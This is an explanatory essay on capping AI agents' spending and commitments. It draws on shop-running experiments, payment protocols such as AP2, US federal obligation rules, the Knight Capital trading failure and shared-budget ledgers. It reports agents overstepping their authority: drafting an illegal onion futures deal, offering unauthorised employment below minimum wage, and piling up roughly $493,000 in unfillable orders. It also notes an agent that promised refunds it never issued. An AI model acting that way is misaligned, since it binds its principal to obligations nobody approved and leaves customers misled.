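# Limiting AI agents by the future obligations they create

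## What an agent's actions leave its owner owing

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching for suppliers, writing emails, and placing and paying for orders. A delegated agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that sets the task and bears the consequences. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical account, calls what the principal grants the agent a mandate, meaning a record of the goal, scope, duration and constraints that the principal creates and can revoke. In practice, according to Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), agents' permissions still centre on price limits, timing and product parameters. A price limit is applied at the moment of purchase and does not add up what the principal will have to pay later because of something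 the agent agreed to today. Banks have long had a similar problem with credit they have promised but not yet paid out, so their methods are an obvious place to look for a remedy.

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, put a Claude-based agent called Claudius in charge of a shop in a San Francisco office lunchroom. In the second phase of the experiment Claudius had a manager, another Claude-based agent named Seymour Cash. Claudius had no payment interface, so that a human would check each purchase. A product engineer asked whether the shop would make a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions in January. Cash drew up the terms, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reproduces: 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop would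 pay the engineer the difference if the price had risen or collect it if the price had fallen. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another member of staff told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan.

Nobody would have paid anything on the day of the agreement. If the January price, P dollars a pound, had been above $0.65, the shop would have owed 400 × (P − 0.65) dollars. It would have owed $60 at $0.80 a pound, the top of the range Cash had found at one supplier, and $260 at $1.30. The amount it could owe had no upper limit. The human check on purchases offered no protection because the shop was not going to buy anything. A colleague who knew of an odd statute stopped the deal.

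### Actions, commitments and obligations

An action is something the agent does at a particular moment, such as making a payment, sending a message or accepting a supplier's terms. A commitment is a contract, promise or grant of authority that can make the principal owe something later. An obligation is what the principal then owes, either money or performance, such as delivering goods. In the onion case, Cash's message accepting the deal would have been the action, the price lock the commitment, and the sum due in January the obligation. One commitment can create many obligations or none. A lease, signed once, creates an obligation every month for years, and the onion contract would have created none for the shop if prices had fallen.

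An agent can make a commitment in words alone, without using a payment tool. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that agents make and cannot keep, looks for promises, offers and pledges to the user in the agent's own replies. It excludes text that the agent drafts for the user to send. It separately judges false reports that something is already done ("Reminder set"), since they promise nothing about the future. This section instead covers promises to outsiders, which may bind the user or the user's company, depending on the agent's authority and on contract law.

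An agent can easily overstep its authority in conversation. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to recruit them as a security officer and began negotiating pay. A colleague had to point out that Claudius wasn't authorised to employ anyone, and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for people, takes from agency law the rule that an agent should take binding steps only within the authority granted, and ask before exceeding it. When an agent does have authority to hire, someone else owes the wages. Luna, an agent that manages a San Francisco shop for Andon Labs, hired two full-time workers, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer and that their pay is guaranteed.

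Obligations can also grow while money appears to be coming in. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines run by AI agents. One agent announced a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including special orders, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. After he spent another $13 on Happy Hour orders, he still had $48,987 in credit. The agent eventually alerted Andon Labs that it had a balance of about $1,001, revenue of $40, and orders that would cost about $493,345 to fill. It then canceled the Happy Hour orders.

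A spending limit would not have applied to any of this until the agent tried to buy the goods. A rule about cash would have worked no better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of June 2025 prints the first-phase instructions to Claudius, which included the line "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0", and the Happy Hour agent was solvent by that test.

These episodes cost little, mostly because the agents still could not complete an order without a person. That safeguard is already weakening. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service that OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase, but Wagman argues that this requirement will not last and should not, because an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button". In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold belongings for the company's employees without going back to them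 for approval, and in one of the four runs the goods were actually exchanged. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has since opened a research preview of Pion, a platform on which people can hand a whole business to agents with email, telephone and banking.

### What settles the later amount

Four kinds of commitment differ in how much anyone can know, when the agent makes them, about what the owner will eventually owe.

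**Known amounts.** With a subscription or a lease at a fixed rent, the total is a matter of multiplication. The founders of Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on Luna's shop at $7,500 a month, as The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports. Over 36 months that is $270,000, against the $100,000 that Luna had to work with. People signed that lease, but agents now sign smaller contracts of the same general type. At a café in Stockholm, an Andon Labs agent called Mona set up the electricity and internet contracts, according to Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human*. (The electricity contract may be only partly of this kind. A trade site, Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, gives its length as three years, but a fixed term does not fix the bill if the tariff or the café's consumption can change.)

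**Amounts that depend on prices.** A supply contract may fix the quantity and leave the price to the market. The onion contract depended on the price even more, because the two sides would have settled only the price movement. The principal can work out what such a contract would cost today, but nobody can know what it will cost on the day of payment, and the cost has no maximum unless the contract caps the price.

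Refund offers, store credit and discount codes give other people the right to make the principal pay or deliver, so the amount owed depends on how many of them use it. There is usually a maximum, which is what the principal would owe if everyone claimed, but the actual amount is likely to be lower. Agents seem to make these commitments easily. Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash partly to stop Claudius giving discounts indiscriminately, and discounts fell by about 80%. Over the same period, Anthropic found, Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Some of the generosity had moved from immediate discounts to claims that customers could use later. The principal still owes the debt if the agent fails to pay it. Brooks mentions an earlier vending test in which the agent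 told customers it would issue refunds and never did.

**Amounts that depend on another agent.** When an agent passes some of its authority to a second agent, what the principal owes depends on what the second agent does. This is now an ordinary way to build such systems. Fortune describes Andon Labs' businesses as each having a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation on legal delegation, a contractual relation in which the agent may pass on part of its authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has authority run from the user to a coordinating agent, then to a sub-agent, then to a tool, and the ceilings on that authority can only be lowered along the way.

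Delegating spending authority to a sub-agent can increase what the principal may owe, unless the sub-agent's limit is deducted from its parent's remaining budget. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that handle money, requires this deduction, so the group can never spend more than the top agent could have spent alone. Without it, a parent with $500 could let two sub-agents spend $500 each, for a total of $1,000, or $1,500 if the parent also spends its own allowance. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats keeping agents within a shared budget as a hard problem even for plain spending, because two branches of a task may call on the same specialist agent, and a restarted process may come back under a new identity and draw on the same credit again. Its remedy is to set budget aside before an action and hold it until the outcome is certain.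 Unlike a lease, a sub-agent's authority is something the principal can usually revoke, but revoking it does not undo an order the sub-agent has already placed, which may itself be a subscription, a supply contract or a refund offer.

An agent's open commitments probably have to be recorded outside the agent, because it may not be able to list them all on request. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, and Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that the likely cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. Once an old order drops out of that window, the agent has no memory of placing it.

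### A purchasing agent's day

The following invented case contains one commitment of each kind. A company gives a purchasing agent a limit of $500 per action, which applies to the money that each action pays out or authorises at the time. In a single day the agent does four things:

- It takes out a 12-month software subscription at $90 a month, which the company cannot cancel, and pays for the first month.
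- It agrees to buy 200 units of a component every month for six months at the market price, currently $2 a unit.
- It offers 50 customers a refund of $40 each, which they can claim at any time in the next 90 days.
- It lets a sub-agent spend up to $500, and can withdraw that permission whenever it likes.

| Commitment | Paid today | May owe later, at today's prices | What settles the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
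| Subscription | $90 | $990 (11 × $90) | Nothing further; the amount is known |
| Supply contract | $0 | $2,400 (6 × 200 × $2) | The market price each month |
| Refund offer | $0 | $2,000 (50 × $40) | How many customers claim |
| Sub-agent's authority | $0 | $500 | What the sub-agent does before the permission ends |
| **Total** | **$90** | **$5,890** | |

The agent has kept to its limit all day. It has spent $90, and the company may owe $5,890 more.

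That second figure is a face value, which counts the full amount of every commitment at today's prices and assumes that all 50 customers claim and the sub-agent spends its whole allowance. The company could end up owing more or less. If the component doubled in price to $4 before the first delivery and stayed there, the supply contract would cost $4,800 and the total would reach $8,290. If no customer claimed, and the agent withdrew the sub-agent's permission before it was used, the company would owe $3,390 at today's prices. What the company owes also differs from what it loses, because it gets a year's software and 1,200 components for its money, though their value to the company depends on whether it still needs them.

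The later payments are also small. At today's prices the company would pay $90 a month for the software, $400 a month for components and $40 per refund, so each payment would fall within a $500 limit. If the price of the component rose above $2.50, a month's delivery would cost more than $500 and the limit would block the payment. But the company would already owe the money by then, so blocking the payment would only put it in breach of contract.

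People who design or oversee such agents can take one of five approaches. They can cap each action and trust that small steps will do limited damage. They can count every commitment against the agent's budget as soon as the agent makes it, even if no money has moved. They can set an exposure budget, as banks do, to limit the estimated total that all open commitments could cost the principal. They can require reserves, collateral or insurance to cover the agent's obligations if they fall due. Or they can withhold the power to make such commitments and leave those decisions to people.

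## The case for limiting each action

A per-action limit checks a single proposed action against rules the principal set in advance. For payments, the usual rules are a maximum price, a list of permitted merchants, an expiry date, and a requirement that a person approve anything above a threshold. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI agreed to let OpenAI's agents pay over Visa's network under similar controls. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) and Visa's own account of the deal both list spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. A cruder version is a wallet holding a fixed sum. MoonPay's PayBox, which Fortune (2026) reported on in July, lets a user load money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency for a Claude or ChatGPT agent to spend.

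Limits on individual actions do not require forecasts. To enforce a $200 maximum, software only has to compare the amount being spent with $200. It does not have to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes or what a component will cost in six months, so it cannot get those estimates wrong.

The limits also hold when the agent itself has gone wrong. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2, an open standard that Google announced in September 2025. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and it treats every language model as a potential attacker. It argues that an attacker may still get the agent to choose a bad product, but that the user's limits keep the worst case "strictly bounded".

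### One payment, step by step

In AP2, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has approved. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and is checked by the merchant, while a payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and is checked by the payment companies. Both are "open" while they contain only limits, and "closed" once they refer to a particular order. If the user is present for the purchase, they sign the closed mandates, but if not, they sign open ones in advance and the agent closes them later.

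The documentation's sample data describe a purchase of the second kind: one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one named merchant for at most $200, within an hour. A card payment for this purchase works as follows.

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows them to the user. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
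2. The user leaves. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and goes to the checkout, where the merchant signs the order.
3. The agent writes closed versions of both mandates and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the order. In the sample data this happens within 20 seconds of the user's approval.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The provider checks the amount and the payee against the user's limits and issues a payment token, sometimes after consulting the card network.
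5. The agent gives the merchant the token and the checkout mandates. The merchant checks that the order is unchanged and within the limits, and asks its payment processor to charge the card.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The request then goes to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it.
7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment and the merchant signs one for the order. AP2 has no settlement step of its own, so the money then moves between the banks through the existing card system.

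Several companies have now checked the purchase, and AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires each of them to do so in deterministic code. The merchant profits from the sale, so having other companies check it too is useful. The spending limit also serves as an approval threshold, so no separate field is needed. If the sneakers cost $210, the check fails, and the agent has to ask the user to sign for that order directly. A merchant that is unsure whether an order matches the user's wishes can also require the user to confirm it.

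The signed records also help settle disputes after a purchase. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer has a record of the order, the AI company has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Under AP2, the user would have signed no mandate for this task, so a merchant that required one would have refused the order. When a user has signed a mandate, anyone settling a dispute can recompute the hashes to see which limits the user approved and which order the merchant offered. PayPal promotes AP2 partly on these grounds, arguing that such evidence keeps accountability predictable for merchants, card issuers and consumers.

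### What a mandate leaves out

Version 0.2 of AP2 defines the following contents.

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Closed checkout mandate | Type and version; the merchant's signed order; a hash of the order; optional creation and expiry times |
| Closed payment mandate | Type and version; the hash of the order; payee; amount; card or other payment instrument; optionally a payment initiation provider, a payment date, risk signals, and creation and expiry times |
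| Limits in an open checkout mandate | Permitted merchants; permitted items and quantities |
| Limits in an open payment mandate | Range for the amount; permitted payees, instruments and payment initiation providers; range of payment dates; link to the checkout mandate; how often the agent may reuse the mandate; total budget |

AP2 has no field for a merchant's right to renew, a minimum term, a cancellation fee or any other later obligation. The closest feature is "agent recurrence", which lets the agent use one mandate repeatedly, at intervals from daily to annual or on demand, with an optional maximum number of uses. To enforce the budget, the verifier adds each new payment to the earlier ones and refuses any that would take the total over the maximum. Agent recurrence and the budget govern only payments that the agent starts, so they don't cover a merchant that keeps charging.

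Renewal terms could still appear in the merchant's order, since AP2 leaves the contents of the order open. The sneaker order includes the words "30-day returns", and a software company could similarly write "12-month minimum". None of the standard limits checks that text. A user who is present might read it, though a user who approved the purchase in advance signed before the order existed. The list of permitted items can help if the company sells its monthly and annual plans under separate product codes, because the user can then permit only the monthly one. It doesn't help if there is one product and the minimum term is in its conditions.

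Developers can add a new kind of limit by defining its name, its data fields and a rule for evaluating them, so someone could write one that forbids minimum terms. AP2 treats any limit that the checking software does not recognise as failed. This is the safe choice, but it means a new limit would block purchases until merchants supported it.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a related specification in draft version 0.1, differs on one of these points. It also has the user sign limits that the agent must later show it has respected. Mastercard designed it to work across payment protocols, not to replace them. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops authentication standards, is drawing on both VI and AP2 for its own specifications. The code of Revka, a software framework for running agents, mirrors the VI specification and lists eight kinds of limit. One covers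 recurring payments that the merchant manages, with a frequency, a start date, and an optional end date or number of payments.

| | AP2, version 0.2 | Verifiable Intent, version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per payment | Yes | Yes |
| Total budget | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted merchants and items | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry of an advance authorisation | Optional; as short as the task allows | 24 hours to 30 days |
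| Repeat purchases by the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Renewals charged by the merchant | No | Yes |
| Minimum term | No | No |
| Cancellation fee | No | No |
| Rule on who bears a loss | No | No |

Mastercard's format can record that a merchant may take 12 monthly payments, but not whether the user may stop after three, which determines whether the user owes the other nine. By contrast, MPP, a protocol for payments by machines, lets the seller of a subscription collect at most one charge for each later billing period and requires it to refuse access in any period for which it has not collected the charge. If nothing else in the contract binds the buyer, the only effect of a missed payment is that the service ends.

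### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

By late 2026 agents could buy things for consumers and businesses, but companies were still cautious about letting them buy without approval. OpenAI closed its first attempt at agent shopping, Instant Checkout, in March. Quartz (2026) reports that few merchants had joined, partly because OpenAI charged 4% of each sale. Its replacement, ChatGPT Wallet, asks the user to approve every purchase. Mastercard has announced that agents will be able to buy services for businesses. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy what it needs for an advertising campaign.

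Banks are especially concerned about who would be responsible for fraud when an agent uses a cardholder's account, according to Quartz. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a related problem that a panel discussed at a banking conference in November. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Signed mandates could help with this, provided that the bank receives them. The agent might also get access to more of the account than the purchase requires.

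In Wagman's example, an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card dispute protections, but Wagman argues that those protections do not make clear who bears a loss caused by the agent's judgment. The user might have given a vague instruction, the model might have misread a clear one, or the airline's own agent might have persuaded it to accept worse terms.

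Wagman suggests putting the loss on whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply. She points to the card industry's switch to chips, when companies that had not adopted them became liable for certain counterfeit-fraud losses. At the November panel, PYMNTS reports, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. The panel also heard that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, so the outcome may depend on which card the agent used. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, puts more weight on prevention. He told Umoh, in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, that with a human in the loop "you can say no" even when the agent has gone rogue.

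Legislation has so far focused on records. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. Luitel objects that the act would not expressly require evidence linking the records of the different companies involved. He finds that AP2 provides much of that link but does not specify how long each company must keep its evidence.

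Per-action limits help most with the easier half of this dispute, where an agent exceeds its mandate. If an agent pays $250 on a $200 mandate, the records should show which company failed to check the amount, and there is a reasonable case for making that company pay. The limits help much less when the agent stays within them but chooses badly. Wagman would like mandates to carry instructions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which would restrict what the agent commits the user to as well as what it spends. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent has a standard limit for this.

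### Small actions that add up

Critics of per-action limits object that permitted actions can add up. A $500 cap on each purchase allows ten purchases of $500, and a first payment of $90 can commit the principal to a year of payments. An expiry date on the agent's authority does not prevent such a commitment, because the principal may have to keep paying after that authority ends. An agent with a one-hour mandate could sign up for a 12-month contract.

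Defenders can reply that both schemes already limit more than single actions. If a mandate allows n payments of at most m dollars each and sets a total budget of B dollars, the agent can spend no more than the smaller of n × m and B. Twelve payments of up to $90 could total $1,080, but a $500 budget would stop the agent at $500. The principal can also require approval for anything that recurs. This is a good reply for a household, because most of what a consumer's agent buys is probably either paid for in full at checkout or a subscription at a known price, and a person can approve a subscription once, after reading the terms.

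A cumulative cap loses some of the simplicity that made per-action limits attractive. A company can check a single payment by reading the mandates it receives, but to check a budget it must also know about every earlier payment. In a draft framework published in September, EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, says that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a shared record that persists across all the companies involved. It proposes "Intent Services" through which those companies could register, look up and update what the consumer has authorised. Under AP2, a budget covers only the payments made with one mandate. A principal who signs two mandates has two budgets, so several agents can each obey a cap and together spend more than the principal intended.

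The reply fails when the budget limits what the agent pays but not what the principal owes. Suppose the purchasing agent described earlier had a total budget of $500 when it took out its $90-a-month subscription, which the company cannot cancel for 12 months. The budget would allow five payments, or $450, and block the sixth, but the company would still owe the remaining $630. A budget of $1,080 would have matched the contract, but only someone who knew about the minimum term would have thought to set it, and the mandate has no field showing that term.

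It also fails when there is no checkout. The subscription accounts for $990 of the $5,890 that the company might owe after that agent's day. The other $4,900 comes from a supply contract, a refund offer and a sub-agent's spending authority, none of which involved a payment when the agent agreed to it. AP2 would not have required a mandate for the first two, and its current specification doesn't cover passing mandates from one agent to another. Companies are more exposed to this than households, because their agents negotiate with suppliers and make promises to customers. To limit those commitments, a company would have to check its agent's emails before the agent accepts the supplier's terms or offers the refund.

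## The case for counting every commitment when it is made

Suppose a company can inspect everything its agent agrees to, emails included, before the agreement takes effect. It still has to decide when a commitment uses up budget. A cap on payments subtracts money as it leaves the account. The alternative is to subtract the whole amount when the principal becomes bound, and to keep it subtracted until the principal has paid or no longer owes it:

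budget left = total budget − amounts paid − amounts committed but not yet paid

Under this rule, the full $1,080 for the purchasing agent's 12-month subscription at $90 a month counts against the budget on the day the agent signs, though only $90 leaves the account that day. An agent with a $500 budget could not sign, even though the first payment would fit under a $500 cap on payments.

Like a per-action limit, this rule seems to need no forecast. Software only has to add what the agent is about to promise to what it has already promised. It does not need data on how often customers claim refunds or how reliable the agent is. The rule also applies before the company is bound, when refusing still does little harm.

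### Card holds and federal budgets

Card issuers already count some purchases this way. When a driver puts a card into a petrol pump, nobody yet knows what the fuel will cost, so the station asks the issuer to approve a round sum, say $100. The issuer places an authorisation hold, which lowers the card's available balance by $100. No money has moved, but the driver cannot spend that $100 elsewhere. If the driver takes $42 of fuel, the station collects $42 and the issuer releases the other $58. However, a hold covers only one purchase and usually lasts days rather than the length of a contract.

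The US government applies the same idea to most of what it buys. Congress gives each agency appropriations, which are permissions to spend up to a certain amount for a certain purpose. An agency uses up an appropriation when it enters into an "obligation", which in federal law means both the act of making a binding commitment and the debt that follows. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, explains in its legal manual, *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), that an obligation arises when the agency makes a definite commitment, even if it will pay in a later year. A lease creates a liability for the whole rental period, although most of the rent is not yet due. Under that rule, the three-year lease on Luna's shop would have exceeded Luna's whole budget on the day of signing.

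The Antideficiency Act turns this way of counting into a limit. GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009) quotes its rule that an official may not "make or authorize an expenditure or obligation exceeding an amount available". GAO notes that the Act also forbids officials to commit the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it. An official can therefore break the law by signing a contract, before any money is paid.

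One dispute in the manual closely resembles an agent's refund offer. The federal body behind AmeriCorps, a national service programme, gave grants that let state commissions enrol a set number of participants, who would each earn money for college by completing a term of service. The body argued it had no obligation until people enrolled, because it could suspend enrolment at any time. In 2003 GAO disagreed, finding that the obligation arose when the body awarded the grant, because what happened next depended on the grantees and participants. GAO said the body's power to change the terms made no difference, since otherwise no government contract with a cancellation clause would count as an obligation. A company that followed this reasoning would count all 50 refunds on the day its agent offered them.

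Federal practice gives less support to the claim that counting needs no prediction. When an agency does not know the exact amount it will owe, it must still record an estimate and adjust it as better information arrives. The manual is stricter about letter contracts, short binding agreements that let urgent work start before the full contract is ready. For those, the agency records the most it could owe under the letter.

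The records can also be wrong or late. An unrecorded obligation still binds the government, and courts have sometimes let suppliers recover money under oral agreements that agencies were not allowed to record. GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* include a $1.09 billion violation that the Department of Veterans Affairs reported in November 2020. The department had charged payments for veterans' homes to the wrong account in 2017 and 2018 and did not have enough money in the right one. The reports also list a $498,095 violation dating from September 2017, which the Department of Labor reported in October 2024. An agent can make thousands of commitments in the time an auditor takes to find one, so its ledger has to block a commitment before it takes effect.

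### The limit that Knight Capital lacked

On 1 August 2012, an automated system at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, mistakenly traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, explains how it happened.

Knight's router took in customers' orders, known as parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders, which it sent to exchanges. A function in the router, Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and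 missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg ran without its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

The router turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, averaging about 100 shares each. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Limits on single orders would probably not have caught trades this small. Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but that control did not cover the 212 orders and would not have stopped a duplicate order at a normal price.

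Knight had no firm-wide limit that could automatically stop the router. Some of its trading groups had limits on their positions, meaning the shares they held or owed, but those limits did not count outstanding orders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened. While they looked for the cause, the firm removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

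The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to do the following:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold in total;
- block erroneous orders, such as duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size.

The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

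The Knight case is strong evidence for automatically checking a total against a limit before each action. It is weaker evidence for counting commitments in particular, because a limit on completed trades would also have stopped the router, though somewhat later. Counting commitments matters most when a system acts faster than its positions update, since it can send many more orders before the earlier ones show up. The case also suggests that a crude count can be good enough to stop a runaway system. Knight's unwanted positions had a face value of $6.65 billion, and it lost about 7% of that. Face value was a poor guide to the loss, but a $1 billion limit on it would have stopped the router before it built up a sixth of those positions.

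### Budgets that agents share

Developers of AI agents have had a smaller version of Knight's problem with their own computing bills. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports, from 21 open-source projects, of agents costing more than expected. Most agents run up these costs by calling a language model, which is billed by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. The most serious case cost one user about $2,150. The full catalogue has 110 entries because it also includes requests for budget features and admissions by developers that such features were missing. Of the 110 entries, 27 involve agents that kept retrying something and 11 involve agents that passed work to several others. Because Khan looked for projects with such problems, the catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects but can't show how common they are.

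Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, begin with a more expensive example, in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for 11 days and produced a $47,000 bill. They propose giving each agent a contract that limits its tokens, money, tool calls and time. When an agent delegates, the budgets it gives its sub-agents must add up to no more than its own:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R(parent)

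Here R₁ to Rₖ are the budgets of the k sub-agents. AESP, the payment protocol described earlier, has a similar rule. Ye and Tan also suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the total for unexpected costs and returning each sub-agent's unspent budget to a shared pool.

In a test of the rule on a team of three agents that researched 50 topics, the budgets never added up to more than the total. In one run, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, which was 40% over its budget, before the system halted it. The system could not have detected this sooner, because it measures a call's token use only when the call ends.

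Khan's software deals with this through reservations, which work like the hold at a petrol pump. Before each call, it estimates an upper limit on the cost and subtracts that amount from the budget, or refuses the call if too little is left. Afterwards, it returns the difference between the estimate and the actual cost.

For a single agent, the arithmetic is simple enough that a four-line counter using the same estimates did just as well in Khan's tests. Sharing a budget is harder because two agents can both read the same balance before either subtracts from it. Careless code for shared budgets overspent in all 30 test runs, while three more careful versions, including an ordinary counter with a proper lock, never did. Khan wrote his own version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to another agent. This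 protects a company from those programming mistakes, but not from wrong estimates.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

A model call usually ends within seconds or minutes, and its cost is then clear. A payment to another company can stay uncertain for longer, because the request may succeed but the reply may be lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, by Zhu and Wang, shows how this can break a correctly divided budget. A coordinator is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B.

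| What happens | Payments left if the system refunds timeouts | Payments left if uncertain payments stay charged |
|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one payment each | 2 | 2 |
| B makes its payment | 1 | 1 |
| A requests a payment, and the reply goes missing | 0 | 0 |
| The controller stops waiting for A | 1 | 0 |
| B tries to pay again | 0 (B pays) | 0 (the system refuses) |
| A's original payment completes | 0 | 0 |
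| **Payments made in total** | **3** | **2** |

Waiting longer before the refund would not fix this, because no wait is long enough for the controller to distinguish a failed request from a successful one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang conclude that a timeout alone should never release budget.

Their ledger puts every unit of budget in exactly one of six categories:

Available + Transit + Reserved + Quarantined + Committed + Forfeited = Issued

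- **Available** budget is free for an agent to use.
- Budget in **transit** has left one agent, and the next has not yet accepted it.
- **Reserved** budget belongs to a particular payment that the agent has not yet sent.
- **Quarantined** budget belongs to a payment that may have gone out, with an outcome nobody knows.
- **Committed** budget has paid for something. (The word means "spent" here, not "promised".)
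- **Forfeited** budget belongs to a payment whose outcome the operator has given up trying to learn, and nobody may use it again.

When A's reply goes missing, the safe version of the ledger has one unit committed and one quarantined, which leaves none available for B. The equation is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A's quarantined unit moves to committed when a signed receipt arrives. It becomes available again only with proof that the receiver has not accepted the request and never will.

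The equation describes only the ledger, so the protocol also constrains real payments. Each payment must match exactly one ledger entry, and settled charges plus the maximum charge for every uncertain payment must not exceed the budget. If an agent has spent $300 of a $500 budget and has an uncertain payment of up to $150, it can safely spend only another $50.

This guarantee depends on nine assumptions, some of them demanding. It assumes that nobody can forge budget records or issue the same budget twice, and that the system saves each change completely, even if it crashes. All spending must go through a gateway, which identifies each payment correctly, treats repeated copies of a request as one payment, and rejects new requests made under authority that has been replaced. Software that connects different systems must preserve the details of each request. Receipts and proofs of non-payment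 must be authentic, complete and consistent with one another. Finally, every payment must have a maximum charge that the gateway can enforce, because without one the protocol offers no firm limit.

Zhu and Wang checked all 16,592 states of a small model of the protocol and found no violation. They also ran a prototype through ten scenarios, killing its processes nine times, and a separate checker again found no violation. When they deliberately allowed refunds after timeouts, the checks caught the error. This is good evidence that the ledger's logic is sound, but the tests used a simulated gateway rather than a real payment company.

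A real payment company that only issues receipts may be unable to prove that a payment did not happen and never will, so an uncertain payment could tie up budget permanently. Card issuers usually let a hold lapse after a set time instead, which is convenient for the cardholder but can leave too little money if the charge arrives late. Two agents that lose contact with each other create a similar trade-off. If both may spend the last $50, they can spend $100 in total, so the company must divide the money in advance or make at least one agent wait.

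The protocol would also need some changes to handle longer commitments. A receipt closes a payment and prevents any further charge under the same entry, so a 12-month subscription would need 12 reservations, all made on the day the agent signs.

### What the ledger would do to the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing agent has a total budget of $5,000, and its company counts each commitment at today's prices. The subscription takes $1,080, including the first payment, and the supply contract takes $2,400. That leaves $1,520, so the software blocks the refund offer, which would need $2,000. The agent could offer refunds to 38 customers instead of 50, but it would then have nothing left for its sub-agent. Or it could drop the offer, give the sub-agent $500 and keep $1,020.

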